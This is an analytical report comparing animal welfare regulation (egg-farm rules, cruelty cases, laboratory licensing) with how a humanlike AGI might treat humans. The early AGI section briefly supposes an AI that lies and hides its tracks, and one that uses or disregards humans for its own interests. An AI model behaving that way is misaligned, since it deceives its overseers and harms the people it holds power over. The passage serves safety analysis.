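# Animal welfare regulation as limited compassion, and what it suggests about a humanlike AGI

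## What welfare regulation is, and the question it raises about a humanlike AGI

Animal welfare regulation is the body of law that limits what people may do to the animals they use for food, research, clothing and work. Most of it still allows those uses. A typical example is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999), which sets minimum standards for hens on egg farms with 350 birds or more. Farmers who keep hens in cages must use "enriched" cages, which give each bird at least 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper, and contain a nest, 15 centimetres of perch per hen, and litter for pecking and scratching. The older barren cage, which the Council prohibited from January 2012, could be as small as 550 square centimetres per hen and needed no nest, perch or litter. Someone must also look at every hen at least once a day, and the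 birds must have roughly eight hours of unbroken darkness.

The same directive defines laying hens by their use, as mature birds kept for egg production. The aisles between tiers of cages must be 90 centimetres wide, partly to make "depopulation" (removing the whole flock) easier, and workers must disinfect the cages before the next batch arrives. Mutilation is illegal, except that member states may let trained staff trim the beaks of chicks under ten days old so that the hens do not later peck each other to death. The cage door must be large enough for a worker to take out an adult hen without causing her unnecessary suffering. The directive does not cover where she goes next. It sets no minimum lifespan, and it neither forbids farmers to kill hens whose laying has dropped off nor addresses whether anybody needs the eggs.

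### Treatment, killing and use

A rule about animals can govern how people treat an animal while it is alive, whether they may kill it, and whether they may use it at all. A law can restrict one of these without restricting the others. The hen directive covers only treatment. A law that let farmers sell eggs but made them keep old hens until they died naturally would restrict killing but not use. A ban on egg farming would end the use, but farmers might well kill every remaining hen the week before it took effect.

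Such a ban would end "instrumental use", a general term for keeping, working, experimenting on or killing a being for someone else's benefit.

Welfare rules regulate the treatment of animals closely but barely address killing them. *Animal welfare and society* (Francione, 2022) traces this to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), who held that an animal's suffering counts morally however limited its intelligence. On Francione's reading, Bentham also held that animals are not self-aware and so have no interest in continuing to live. A cow, on this view, cares how people treat and slaughter her, but not whether they kill her. If Bentham was right, a good enough cage and a painless death would meet all our moral obligations to an animal. If he was wrong, a rule like the hen directive leaves out the most serious harm, which is the killing itself.

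Welfarism is one of three positions on this issue. It holds that people may use animals for human purposes if they treat them humanely and spare them unnecessary suffering. *Animal welfare and ethics in food and agriculture* (Blaxter, Åsbjer and Fraanje, 2024) lists five overlapping meanings of the word, including a philosophical one on which welfare is the only thing that matters and death as such does not. It also separates all five from animal welfare science, the study of how well animals are doing, since a scientist can measure a hen's distress without believing that anyone may keep her.

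Abolitionism is the view that people should stop using animals, however well they treat them. Some abolitionists hold it because they judge the harms of livestock farming so large, and so hard to reduce, that stopping is the only acceptable remedy. Much better farms could in principle change their minds. Francione, a law professor and probably the best-known abolitionist, argues instead that every sentient being has a right not to be used exclusively as a resource, and that better conditions don't make such use acceptable. He rejects eggs and milk along with meat, and he thinks welfare law can do little for animals while they remain property.

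Protectionism, which Francione calls "new welfarism", is the view that welfare reforms are worth having and can lead towards the end of animal use. A protectionist and a welfarist may campaign for the same cage law with opposite aims. Whether such reforms do lead towards abolition is disputed.

Most people seem to hold views close to welfarism, though surveys measure this badly. Blaxter and colleagues cite a 2015 Gallup poll of 1,024 American adults, in which 32% agreed that animals should have exactly the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. Only 3% agreed that animals need little protection because they are "just animals". Nearly two thirds picked neither statement. The 32% figure is also unreliable. Taken literally, the statement those people agreed with rules out livestock farming, yet the better surveys put vegans at around 2% of the population in the United States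 and Britain.

Concern for farm animals is also very common internationally, and so is buying what the farms produce. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites a survey in which over 75% of respondents across 14 countries agreed that the welfare of farm animals "is important to me", about the same share as for companion animals. Blaxter and colleagues estimate that the food system holds some 32 billion land vertebrates at any given moment, or about four for every person alive. Open Philanthropy's figure for factory farms is over a dozen animals per person, which presumably counts fish.

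### Brain-like AGI and why anyone would give it social instincts

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI as capable as people at every kind of task. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would use learning and motivation algorithms like those of the human brain. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes its arrival as less like today's AI and "more like inviting a new intelligent species onto our planet".

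The design rests on a theory of the brain that Byrnes sets out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). One part of the brain, which includes the cortex, starts in a more or less random state and learns over a lifetime. Another part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Some of these drives are social, and compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness develop from them. In an AGI, the reward function would play the role of these drives. It is code that scores what happens as good or bad, and the system learns what to want from those scores. Byrnes thinks the reward function is the most important place to intervene because programmers can write whatever they like in it.

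In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a research team that has a working brain-like AGI with no social drives. He expects it to behave like a ruthless sociopath, lying and covering its tracks whenever that brings reward. The team asks him for a better reward function, and he begins his answer by arguing that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably can too, and if humans can't, there was never much hope anyway.

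Byrnes had made a related case in the twelfth post of his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), which compared "controlled AGI" with "social-instinct AGI". Designers of a controlled AGI pick a specific goal and build the machine to pursue it, while designers of a social-instinct AGI reproduce the drives behind human kindness and trust the process. Billions of humans have these social instincts and are sometimes altruistic, whereas nature has no example of a controlled AGI. Byrnes recommended work on both, but he has since become much more pessimistic about control.

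Byrnes proposes to copy only part of the set. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's pain, for instance, and keep what he calls Sympathy Reward, a signal that makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's suffering feel bad (the subject of *Social drives 1*, 2025). Even a faithful copy could turn out differently in a machine. An AGI would probably not grow up in a human body or a human community, it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain can hold, and neuroscientists may never work out all of the original circuitry. Byrnes concludes that nobody can predict how the AGI will behave simply by looking at how people do. This weakens the reassuring comparison with kind humans and any alarming comparison equally.

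People also disagree about whether an AI needs humanlike motives to be safe. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI's motives need not resemble a person's, as long as they lead it to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. On that view, developers could aim directly at safe conduct, and the history of human compassion would matter much less.

### The worry

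Byrnes's argument from human example draws on what people do for other people. People's treatment of the other species they hold power over is a less encouraging example. The humans who built factory farms had all the social instincts that he hopes to borrow. Many of them felt sorry for the animals, and their governments passed laws about cages, transport and slaughter, but these laws mostly regulated the use of animals rather than ending it. Open Philanthropy argues that humanity has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to, so poverty does not explain why it continues today.

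In his 2026 notes, Byrnes suggests that an AGI should care specifically about people, and that animals can then be treated well to the extent that people want them to be. He adds that people mostly do want this "when it's costless". An AGI might have the same attitude towards people, wishing them well until their welfare gets in the way of something else it wants.

If an AGI had humanlike empathy, interests of its own, and as much power over humans as humans have over animals, would it limit humans' suffering while continuing to use them, as humans have done with animals? Its interests matter here because a sympathetic AGI with nothing to gain would have no reason to use anybody. Byrnes thinks such interests are likely to emerge. In a world with many AGIs, he expects competitive pressure to replace "joyous, generous" ones with selfish ones, even if the first builders were careful.

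### Four outcomes

The animal cases do not divide into "kind" and "cruel", so this report sorts the possible answers into four outcomes and names each one.

| Outcome | Suffering | Use and killing | How people already behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Counts for nothing | Whatever is convenient | Towards bacteria |
| Welfarist treatment | Limited, up to some cost | The stronger party keeps the right to use, confine and kill | Towards hens in enriched cages |
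| An end to use | May still go unrelieved | The stronger party gives up the use | Towards animals on fur farms, where a ban has closed them |
| Active care | Relieved for the sufferer's own sake | No use as a mere resource | Towards a well-loved dog |

One of the failures Byrnes fears is an AGI that cares about human welfare as little as most people care about the welfare of microbes. Such an AGI need not hate humans or have any use for them, just as a person cleaning a kitchen counter doesn't hate the bacteria on it. Welfarist treatment is a different danger, because there the AGI notices human suffering, minds it, and takes some trouble to reduce it.

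Francione draws the line between welfarist treatment and active care. When people talk about a pet's welfare, he observes, they mean roughly what they would mean for a child, the conditions in which it will thrive. They cannot mean that for an animal they have already decided to kill. For farm and laboratory animals, "welfare" means good treatment within the limits set by how people use them. He thinks these limits are almost entirely economic, a stronger claim that this report will test against the cases.

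Active care can go along with nearly total control, since even a devoted owner decides where the dog lives and whether it breeds. Care also involves more than producing pleasure. Byrnes warns that an AGI that valued only good feelings might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Nobody would be suffering, but the AGI would be ignoring what people wanted to do with their lives.

Ending the use of animals or humans does not ensure that they will be helped or protected from other harms. A company that stops testing on rabbits has no further obligation to help them, and an AGI that had no use for humans might still build over the land they live on.

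People do all four at once, with different animals and sometimes with members of the same species. One rabbit may be a pet while another is an experimental subject in a laboratory. An AGI would not have to adopt a single policy for all humans either.

### The nine cases

Each of the next nine cases tests compassion at a different point where it might fail. Cruelty law shows how much suffering a human purpose can excuse. Animal experiments involve a weightier purpose, human health, in a field whose declared principles include replacing the animals altogether. The laying hen's cage is about money, and who pays when a hen gets more room. The meat chicken is about scale, since the law and the intensity of the farming grew together. Slaughterhouses are about the killing itself, and the laws that keep the public from seeing it. The egg industry's killing of male chicks within hours of hatching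 isolates Bentham's question of whether a death without pain is a harm. Chimpanzees, octopuses and mice show where lawmakers draw the boundary of concern, and how little it may depend on what an animal can feel.

The other two cases are included to show outcomes other than regulation. Governments have banned some uses of animals, including certain kinds of fur farming, the dog meat trade in South Korea, and cosmetics tests. Other uses shrank or disappeared when something replaced the animal, as engines replaced working horses. Cultivated meat may or may not do the same for livestock. These outcomes matter a great deal for the question about AGI because they may show what it takes for a powerful species to stop using other animals. The nine cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds of any outcome.

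## Cruelty law: what counts as unnecessary suffering

The hen directive applies to one kind of farm and specifies what the farmer must provide, down to the centimetre. Cruelty law is older and covers almost anyone who hurts an animal in human keeping, but the act is a crime only if the suffering was unnecessary. The law's reach therefore depends on what counts as necessary, and British and Irish judges were already disagreeing about that in the 1880s.

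### From Martin's Act to the Animal Welfare Act

In 1822 Britain's Parliament passed one of the first national cruelty statutes, known as Martin's Act after its sponsor, the Irish MP Richard Martin. It punished people who wantonly and cruelly beat or ill-treated horses, sheep and cattle. A broader statute of 1849 covered "any animal" but still left "cruelly" undefined, so judges had to define it. Mr Justice Wightman read it as "the unnecessary abuse of the animal", and later courts adopted his phrase. In 1911 Parliament made it an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to a domestic or captive animal, and most British cruelty prosecutions rested on that statute for the rest of the century.

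The current rule for England and Wales is section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*. A person commits an offence by causing a protected animal (roughly, a vertebrate in human keeping) to suffer unnecessarily, if he knew or ought to have known that it would suffer. Neglect counts as well as violence. The section gives courts five things to consider when they decide whether suffering was unnecessary:

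- whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it;
- whether the conduct complied with the relevant legislation, or with a licence or official code of practice;
- whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting a person, property or another animal;
- whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose;
- whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have acted in the same way.

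The government's explanatory notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* tell courts to weigh these factors against one another, so no single one settles a case. The notes give the example of a police horse that suffers during riot control, where protecting people may well make the suffering necessary. They add that a farmer would not normally commit an offence if the suffering inevitably follows from complying with regulations or a code, and this covers a great deal of ordinary farming.

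Section 4 also does not apply to killing an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner". A farmer who painlessly kills a healthy cow because her milk yield has dropped doesn't have to show any legitimate purpose. The criminal law here makes the same distinction between suffering and death that Bentham made.

Since 2019, someone who injures a police dog or horse while an officer is using it reasonably cannot plead that he was protecting himself or his property. Parliament could rule out profit as a justification in the same way, but it has not done so in section 4.

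### Ford v Wiley

The leading case on necessity is much older than the 2006 Act. In October 1888 a Norfolk farmer called Wiley had his men saw the horns off thirty-two oxen. They fixed each animal's head between two oak posts, and two men held it while a third cut through the horns close to the skull with a common saw. One of the men, Feek, said that you might have heard the animals a mile off and that he would never do it again. Twenty-five days after the operation, pus was still running down the cheeks of three of the cattle.

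The Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals took Wiley to court. The local justices refused to convict him because he honestly believed the operation was good for the animals and the public, according to *Dishorning Cattle*, a press report of the time held by the National Library of New Zealand. The society's case then went to two judges in London, Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins, who decided it in the Queen's Bench Division as *Ford v. Wiley* (1889).

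Wiley's side argued that dehorned cattle fattened faster, could not gore each other, took up less room in a yard or railway truck, and sold for 20 to 40 shillings more each. The judges accepted some of this, including the higher price. Hawkins held that a prosecutor had to prove that the animal suffered and that the person had no good reason for causing the suffering. A good reason required a legitimate purpose and proportionate means. If the pain far outweighed the importance of the purpose, Hawkins said, the owner should give up the purpose.

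Wiley lost on nearly every point. Cutting off only the tip of the horn was less painful and stopped cattle from butting, and veterinary witnesses with decades of experience had never known it to fail. He could also have bought a naturally hornless breed for slightly more money. Coleridge thought that selling a beast for an extra 40 shillings might be profitable or convenient but was not necessary, and that a few pounds were grossly out of proportion to the torment. Wiley's belief that the law was on his side did not help him, because Hawkins feared that such a defence would leave animals unprotected from ignorant and greedy owners.

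Both judges also relied on what other farmers did. Farmers across nearly all of England and Wales had given up dehorning at least twenty years earlier, and their cattle grazed, fattened and travelled to market with their horns on. Those farmers cared about money as much as Wiley did, so if they could manage without dehorning, it was hard to see why he needed it.

The judges took the purpose of raising cattle for granted, without asking whether anyone needed the beef. Coleridge judged sawing off the horns against that purpose. He allowed as necessary whatever would fit an animal for its "ordinary use", and he considered castrating bulls lawful because farmers could not otherwise keep them.

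Where dehorning was common, courts reached the opposite result. In an Irish case of 1885, one judge reasoned that pain could not be unnecessary if it helped an owner get his animals ready for slaughter faster or more cheaply. In *Todrick v Wilson* (1891), heard by the High Court of Justiciary, a Scottish cattle dealer had also sawn the horns off thirty-two oxen. Some of them became feverish and could not eat. But farmers in Fife, Perthshire and three other counties regularly did the same, and the court found no offence. Besides custom, the cases differed in that the lower court in Scotland had found as a fact that dehorning protected the cattle from each other and that tipping worked less well.

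In May 1891, according to Hansard, a Norfolk MP complained to the House of Commons that *Ford v Wiley* had seriously hurt his county's farmers, while Irish and Scottish judges allowed the dehorning of cattle. He asked the government to make the law uniform.

### Exemptions for customary farming

Farm animal cruelty in the United States is generally a matter of state criminal law, and many states have largely stopped courts from deciding whether common farming practices cause unnecessary suffering. They do this by exempting "customary" or "normal" practices from their cruelty statutes. Wolfson (1999), in *McLibel*, counted thirty states that exempted some of these practices, including twenty-five that exempted all of them, though the count is now old.

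Under an exemption of this kind, a court doesn't have to ask, as Hawkins did, how much an operation hurts, what it achieves or whether something gentler would do. It only has to find out what other farmers do. Wiley would probably still have lost in Norfolk, where his neighbours had only recently taken the practice up again, but he would have been safe in Fife. The exemption also protects a painful practice most when it is most widespread, and therefore when the most animals suffer from it.

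New Jersey's legislature chose a different test, whether treatment was "humane". In 1996 it told the state's Department of Agriculture to write standards for the "humane" treatment of livestock, and said that farmers who followed them would be presumed innocent of cruelty. The department was supposed to finish in six months but took eight years. It defined "humane" as "marked by compassion, sympathy, and consideration for the welfare of animals". It then permitted every "routine husbandry practice", meaning any technique commonly taught by veterinary schools, agricultural colleges or the advisers who work with farmers.

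Animal protection groups sued, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2008) agreed that a "routine" practice is not necessarily humane. The judges noted that Pennsylvania exempted "normal" farming and Colorado exempted "accepted" practices, but New Jersey's legislators had avoided those words. Officials had also approved whatever the colleges taught without finding out what it was, and began collecting course materials only after the case was under way. The court struck down the exemption for routine practices and a rule that let farmers cut off part of a dairy cow's tail, a practice that the American and Canadian veterinary associations opposed and the department itself discouraged.

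The groups did much worse on the other operations. The judges accepted that workers could humanely castrate animals, trim hens' beaks and cut turkeys' toes. They objected mainly that the department had never defined the "knowledgeable individual" who was supposed to do this while minimising pain. The groups argued that birds peck each other because farmers crowd them together. The court treated crowding as a philosophical debate that the legislature had not settled, and it counted beak trimming as a benefit to the hens given their living conditions. On this reasoning, a farmer's decision to crowd the birds helps to justify cutting their beaks.

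Campaigners called the decision monumental, but Francione disagreed in *A “Monumental” Decision?* (2008), pointing out that the court had upheld crates for pregnant pigs and veal calves and had not banned any practice. He thought the judges had shown officials how to write weak rules that would survive a challenge. He has good evidence for this, since the court said it would not have objected if the department had first examined a number of colleges and relied on the ones that taught humane methods.

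### The McLibel judgment

In 1997, an English judge considered normal farming practice in a libel case. McDonald's had sued two London campaigners, Helen Steel and Dave Morris, over a leaflet that accused the company of torturing and murdering animals, among other things. English libel law required the defendants to prove that the leaflet was true. Wolfson observes that the court therefore had to decide whether a reasonable person would consider common farming practices cruel, regardless of whether they were crimes.

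In *Justice Bell's Verdict*, Bell (1997) judged cruelty by whether a practice was deliberate and whether the suffering was intense enough and lasted long enough to deserve the word. He would not call a practice cruel just because it caused some stress, since ordinary people accept that handling and transport do so. Nor would he accept a practice just because it was normal in modern farming, as this would "hand the decision as to what is cruel to the food industry completely". He found official codes useful but did not feel bound by them.

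The battery cage failed that standard. According to McSpotlight, a website set up by the campaigners' supporters, which published a summary of the judgment, Bell found the severe restriction of the hens' movement cruel, though not their lack of open air or sunlight, and he held McDonald's responsible. The cages remained legal because a libel judgment could not ban them. Wolfson calls this a contradiction, since a court had found that farmers were treating animals cruelly and the cruelty statutes still allowed them to continue.

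Steel and Morris also argued that killing animals on such a scale was cruel in itself. Bell disagreed. He thought accusing a company of "murdering" animals for food was not defamatory, because most people in Britain eat meat and presumably do not think badly of those who supply it.

### Francione's property argument

Why do so many courts examine how people treat animals and so few examine the use itself? Francione's answer is that animals are property. In *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education* (2012) and elsewhere, he argues roughly as follows:

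1. Animals are things that people own, and their value in law is what they are worth to their owners.
2. Unlike a car, an animal has interests, and protecting them costs money.
3. Owners are entitled to use their property. Courts therefore don't ask whether the use is necessary, only whether the suffering is necessary given the use.
4. A rational owner does not damage his own property for nothing, just as a sensible driver does not take a hammer to her car. Legislators and judges therefore trust farmers to know how much suffering the work requires, and they treat customary practice as humane.
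5. Customary practice is whatever makes production efficient. "Necessary" suffering then comes to mean the suffering that an efficient owner's business involves, and the law forbids only suffering that has no economic purpose.

If this is right, cruelty law requires little more than what a well-informed owner would do anyway. That would still leave room for a great deal of suffering. In the McLibel case, Bell accepted evidence that individual chickens are worth so little that a producer can expect to lose a percentage of them and still make a profit. The main scientific witness said that few of the welfare improvements he would recommend had much commercial advantage.

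The philosopher Michael Allen Fox wrote a book defending animal experiments but later changed his mind. His *On the "Necessary Suffering" of Nonhuman Animals* (1997) sets out a fuller version of the argument in fifteen steps. Fox agrees that "necessary suffering" is an empty phrase. He argues that people decide to do something that requires animals to suffer, then call the suffering necessary because of that decision. But he allows that welfarism may have had a small good effect as a set of attitudes, even if the legal concept had none.

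The third step is the strongest. Coleridge took beef farming for granted, the New Jersey judges did the same with livestock farming in general, and section 4 exempts humane killing whatever its purpose.

The last step goes too far. Wiley lost even though his purpose was economic and the court described it in shillings. A defender of Francione could reply that Wiley was not an efficient owner by English standards, because nearly every other farmer in the country managed without sawing off horns, and that courts in Ireland and Scotland sided with farmers where dehorning was common. This reply has some force, but it replaces the claim that only pointless suffering is illegal with the weaker claim that courts rarely condemn what most local producers do.

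An Israeli case is a problem even for the weaker claim. In *Noah v Attorney General* (2003), a majority of Israel's Supreme Court struck down the regulations that let farmers force-feed geese for foie gras, because the practice violated the country's cruelty statute. The judges delayed the ruling's effect until 2005. Force-feeding failed the test even though the whole industry relied on it, the government had expressly permitted it, and it made money. But foie gras is a luxury, and Israelis remained free to raise and kill geese for meat, so the ruling does not show that a court would do the same to a staple food. When the New Jersey petitioners raised foie gras five years later, the judges there dealt with it in a footnote and left it to the legislature.

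Ownership may also explain less than Francione thinks. Wiley owned his oxen, and the court still overruled his judgement about what they were for and how to treat them. Hawkins took his baseline from the part that animals play "by common consent", and Bell took his from the fact that most people eat meat. Both deferred to the public. If public opinion is what limits cruelty law, ending animals' legal status as property might change little while most people still wanted meat, and a change in public taste could make a use "unnecessary" even while animals were still property. Francione concedes that stronger protection is possible in theory, but he doubts that it will happen because producers and consumers would both resist the cost.

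### Who brings the cases

A cruelty statute has no effect on a farm unless someone is willing to prosecute. In *Ford v Wiley* a charity prosecuted, and it had to appeal because the local justices sided with the farmer. In Scotland a public prosecutor brought the case against the cattle dealer. Wolfson explains that in the United States a person who believes battery cages are cruel must first persuade a state criminal prosecutor to act, and then faces the statutory exemptions.

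At the time of the 2008 case, New Jersey left most enforcement to its own Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Farmers had extra protection under the state's livestock law, which requires a written warning before any arrest for a first offence that is minor or incidental (Association of Prosecuting Attorneys, *New Jersey Animal Cruelty Summary*, 2025).

In Britain the most detailed farm standards are also the hardest to enforce directly. *One Billion Crimes* (2023), an article in the *UK Journal of Animal Law*, compares the six pages of binding rules for pigs in the farm regulations with the fifty-four pages of the official code of practice. Breaking the code is not an offence, and a prosecutor can use a breach only as evidence that suffering was unnecessary or that the farmer failed to meet the animals' needs.

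Wolfson, a lawyer, thought that courts rarely, if ever, scrutinise the treatment of farm animals, though this was his impression rather than a finding from a count of prosecutions. Part of the difficulty is getting evidence. McDonald's refused to let Steel and Morris inspect any of the British farms or slaughterhouses that supplied it, so they had to prove most of their cruelty case through the company's own witnesses.

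## Animal experiments: the Three Rs and how far they have been applied

Cruelty law usually judges an act after it has happened, and only if somebody prosecutes. Many countries instead require scientists to get permission before they experiment on animals. Britain requires it for any experiment that might cause a living vertebrate, octopus or squid at least as much pain or distress as a properly inserted needle. The experiments also serve weightier purposes than Wiley's extra 40 shillings a head, such as finding out whether a new medicine will poison people. Replacing animals is one of the field's declared principles, so laboratories are a fair test of whether regulation can lead people to stop using them.

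### The Three Rs

In 1954 the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, a British charity, sponsored a study of humane technique in laboratories. The resulting book, *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (Russell and Burch, 1959), sorted the ways of making experiments less inhumane into replacement, reduction and refinement, now known as the Three Rs.

Replacement means using non-sentient material instead of conscious animals. For decades, manufacturers checked injectable medicines for fever-causing contaminants by injecting a sample into rabbits and taking their temperature. The UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) describes the substitute test, in which a technician adds the sample to human blood cells and measures the immune signals they release.

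Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount of information with the same precision. Russell and Burch pointed out that removing an unwanted source of variation makes an experiment more precise, so it needs fewer animals. The number required is roughly proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so if more uniform housing halves the standard deviation of a measurement, researchers need about a quarter as many mice to detect the same effect.

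Refinement means making procedures less painful or distressing for the animals that are still used, for example by giving a rat pain relief after surgery.

These aims can conflict. A laboratory that uses one dog for three experiments, rather than a different dog for each, uses fewer animals, but that dog endures more.

Russell and Burch wrote as scientists addressing other scientists. NSW DPIRD's *Replacement, Reduction and Refinement (3 Rs)*, an Australian government guide, still quotes their argument that humane treatment, "far from being an obstacle", is a prerequisite for successful experiments. A frightened or sick animal gives unreliable results. Hubrecht and Carter (2019), in *The 3Rs and Humane Experimental Technique*, trace the Three Rs to the pair's non-confrontational approach. Tannenbaum and Bennett (2015), in *Russell and Burch's 3Rs Then and Now*, describe Russell and Burch's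 book as a proposal for a new applied science that would improve both the research and the treatment of the animals.

Russell and Burch expected replacement to be gradual and thought it unlikely ever "to absorb the whole of experimental biology", so the Three Rs were not a plan to abolish animal experiments.

### From a book to a licence

Scientists paid little attention to the Three Rs at first, according to *Replacement, reduction and refinement* (2002), and the book that introduced them went out of print. The ideas later shaped the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which replaced a British statute of 1876. Before granting a project licence, officials must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the work's expected benefit. They must also be satisfied that no method without animals would work, that the project uses as few animals as possible, and that it keeps suffering to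 a minimum.

This harm-benefit test goes further than cruelty law usually does. Coleridge and Hawkins took beef farming for granted and asked whether it required sawing off horns, whereas an official reviewing an experiment has to ask whether the experiment is worth doing at all. But nobody can measure a mouse's distress and a possible cancer treatment on the same scale, and the benefit is a forecast made initially by the person who wants the licence.

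Directive 2010/63 set similar rules for the whole European Union. Each procedure gets a severity class in advance (non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe), and laboratories later report how severe it proved to be. The directive also bans procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. A member state may provisionally allow such a procedure for exceptional scientific reasons, but it must justify the decision to the European Commission and the other member states.

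The same directive sets the goal of phasing out animal testing as soon as scientifically possible, and the European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) repeats that goal. The hen directive sets no similar goal for egg farming. Under the laboratory directive, switching to a species that may have less capacity for pain also counts as refinement, so moving an experiment from mice to fish can qualify as progress.

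In 1985, the US Congress required research institutions to set up committees to review proposed animal experiments. Each committee must include a veterinarian and at least one member from outside the institution, but the committees belong to the institutions whose work they approve. The main federal animal welfare law excludes most laboratory mice and rats, though institutions that receive federal health funding must have committees review work on those animals too.

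### One experiment, from application to death

Suppose a researcher at a British university wants to know whether a new drug slows tumour growth. She plans to implant cancer cells under the skin of sixty mice, give half the drug, and measure the tumours for several weeks.

The university needs a licence for its premises, the researcher needs one for herself, and the project needs a third. In the project application, she sets out her objectives, the harm she predicts, the benefits she hopes for, and the number of mice she plans to use, and she explains how the plan complies with the Three Rs. The university's Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body reviews the application first. The Home Office, which regulates animal research, then decides whether to grant the licence, and publishes a plain-language summary if it does. There were 2,294 active project licences at 131 establishments at the end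 of 2025, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026).

The licence limits how severely any mouse may suffer. It also sets humane endpoints, which are predefined signs that staff must kill an animal, treat it or withdraw it from the experiment to prevent further suffering. In this study, the endpoints might be a tumour 15 millimetres across, the loss of 20% of body weight, or an open sore over the tumour. The researcher has to choose endpoints late enough to show whether the drug works but early enough that the mice are not yet very ill.

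Animal technicians do most of the checking. They weigh the mice, measure the tumours with callipers, look for hunched or listless animals, and call a vet when they are unsure. When a mouse reaches a limit, someone kills it that day, even if the experiment has two weeks left. The remaining mice are usually killed at the end so the researcher can examine their tumours.

She then reports how severe the procedure was for each mouse. Under the Home Office definitions, "mild" means slight or passing pain or distress, and "moderate" means a significant and easily detectable disturbance that does not threaten life. "Severe" means a major departure from the animal's usual health and well-being, such as a long disease in which it needs help to eat and drink. "Sub-threshold" means the procedure turned out to hurt less than a needle, and "non-recovery" means the animal was under general anaesthesia throughout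 and never woke up.

If a technician finds a mouse dead in its cage, the researcher must report the case as severe unless there is good reason to believe the mouse did not suffer severely before it died. This gives laboratories a reason to watch sick animals closely and kill them before they die of their illness. How an animal dies therefore affects its severity grade, but the death itself does not, which matches Bentham's distinction between suffering and death. The Home Office does not report killing separately.

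### When the endpoint would spoil the result

A researcher who kills a mouse early loses some data. The mice with the fastest-growing tumours are killed first, so an average taken in the last week would describe only the mice with slow-growing tumours. She can instead compare how long the mice in each group took to reach the endpoint.

This is much harder when death is what the experiment measures. In an LD50 test, technicians give groups of animals, typically rats, different doses of a chemical to find the dose that kills half of a group. The UK government says these tests are among the few in which death is the intended endpoint, and associates them with the highest levels of suffering. Regulators no longer require them for medicines, but some chemical and pesticide rules still do.

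One refinement is to stop the test when rats show "evident toxicity", clinical signs that predict death, instead of waiting for them to die. International guidelines allow this for both inhaled and swallowed chemicals. Few laboratories have adopted it for swallowed chemicals, because guidance is lacking and companies are unsure whether regulators will accept the results. If regulators reject them, a company could have to repeat the test.

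The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) records 17,156 uses of animals in lethal-dose tests in the EU and Norway in 2023, down 28% from 2018. Of the rodent uses, 61% were severe. Potency tests on batches of vaccines and other products accounted for a much larger number of severe uses, 83,179, because there were about 455,000 of these tests.

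Animals can also suffer severely when no measurement depends on their suffering. In the ascites method of making antibodies, a technician injects cells into a mouse's abdomen, which swells with fluid, and then drains the fluid to collect the antibodies. In 2023 laboratories used the method about 36,000 times, nearly always in France, and 95% of the uses were severe. Britain recorded none in 2025, and the Home Office notes that a non-animal alternative exists. French laboratories may have persuaded officials that some antibodies can only be made in mice. If they haven't, the directive should have ended their use of the method.

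### What the statistics record

British laboratories carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, the fewest in any year under the 1986 Act. The total fell from 1987 to 2001, rose to a peak in 2015, and has mostly fallen since. Nearly half of the 2025 procedures involved only breeding genetically altered animals, mainly mice, that were never used in an experiment. The number of experiments fell by 8% from the previous year to 1.32 million.

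About 49% of those experiments were mild, 29% moderate, 17% sub-threshold and 4% non-recovery. Severe experiments fell from 3.4% (roughly 49,000) in 2024 to 1.3% (roughly 17,000) in 2025. This is a large improvement if it lasts, but one year's fall could easily reflect which projects happened to be running. Laboratories also sometimes change how they grade severity. Between 2015 and 2017, many breeding procedures moved from "mild" to "sub-threshold", which Home Office inspectors attributed to staff understanding the categories better, with no real change for the animals.

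The European figures cover more animals and a longer decline:

| Uses in the EU and Norway, in millions | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | Share of 2023 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.1% |
| Mild or less | 4.31 | 3.79 | 4.19 | 51.9% |
| Moderate | 3.17 | 3.60 | 2.93 | 36.3% |
| Severe | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 8.7% |
| All uses | 8.98 | 8.48 | 8.08 | 100% |

Severe uses fell by 28% over five years while all uses fell by 10%, so the average use became less severe. Laboratories still reported about 700,000 severe uses in 2023. Severe uses made up 8.7% of the total in Europe and 1.3% in Britain. The European Commission warns against comparing severity even between member states, because a country that does a lot of safety testing will have more severe cases than one that uses animals mostly for teaching, so the gap is not evidence that British scientists treat animals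 better.

Both sets of statistics leave things out. British severity grades exclude harm from housing and transport, so a mouse's months in a small cage do not count. Germany's official count for 2023 was 1.46 million animals, but Doctors Against Animal Experiments' *Animal experimentation statistics* puts the total at 3.5 million by also including animals that laboratories killed without experimenting on them, many of them as "surplus". The group campaigns against all animal experiments, but its complaint about the official count is fair. Two million painless deaths matter to anyone who thinks death harms a mouse, though perhaps not to someone who worries only about suffering.

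### Which of the three has moved most

Reduction is almost impossible to judge from these figures, because Russell and Burch meant using fewer animals to get the same information, and the statistics don't measure the information gained. The Royal Society of Biology's *2024 national statistics on the use of animals in science released* (2025) similarly notes that Britain's falling total may reflect the Three Rs but may also reflect changes in funding and research priorities.

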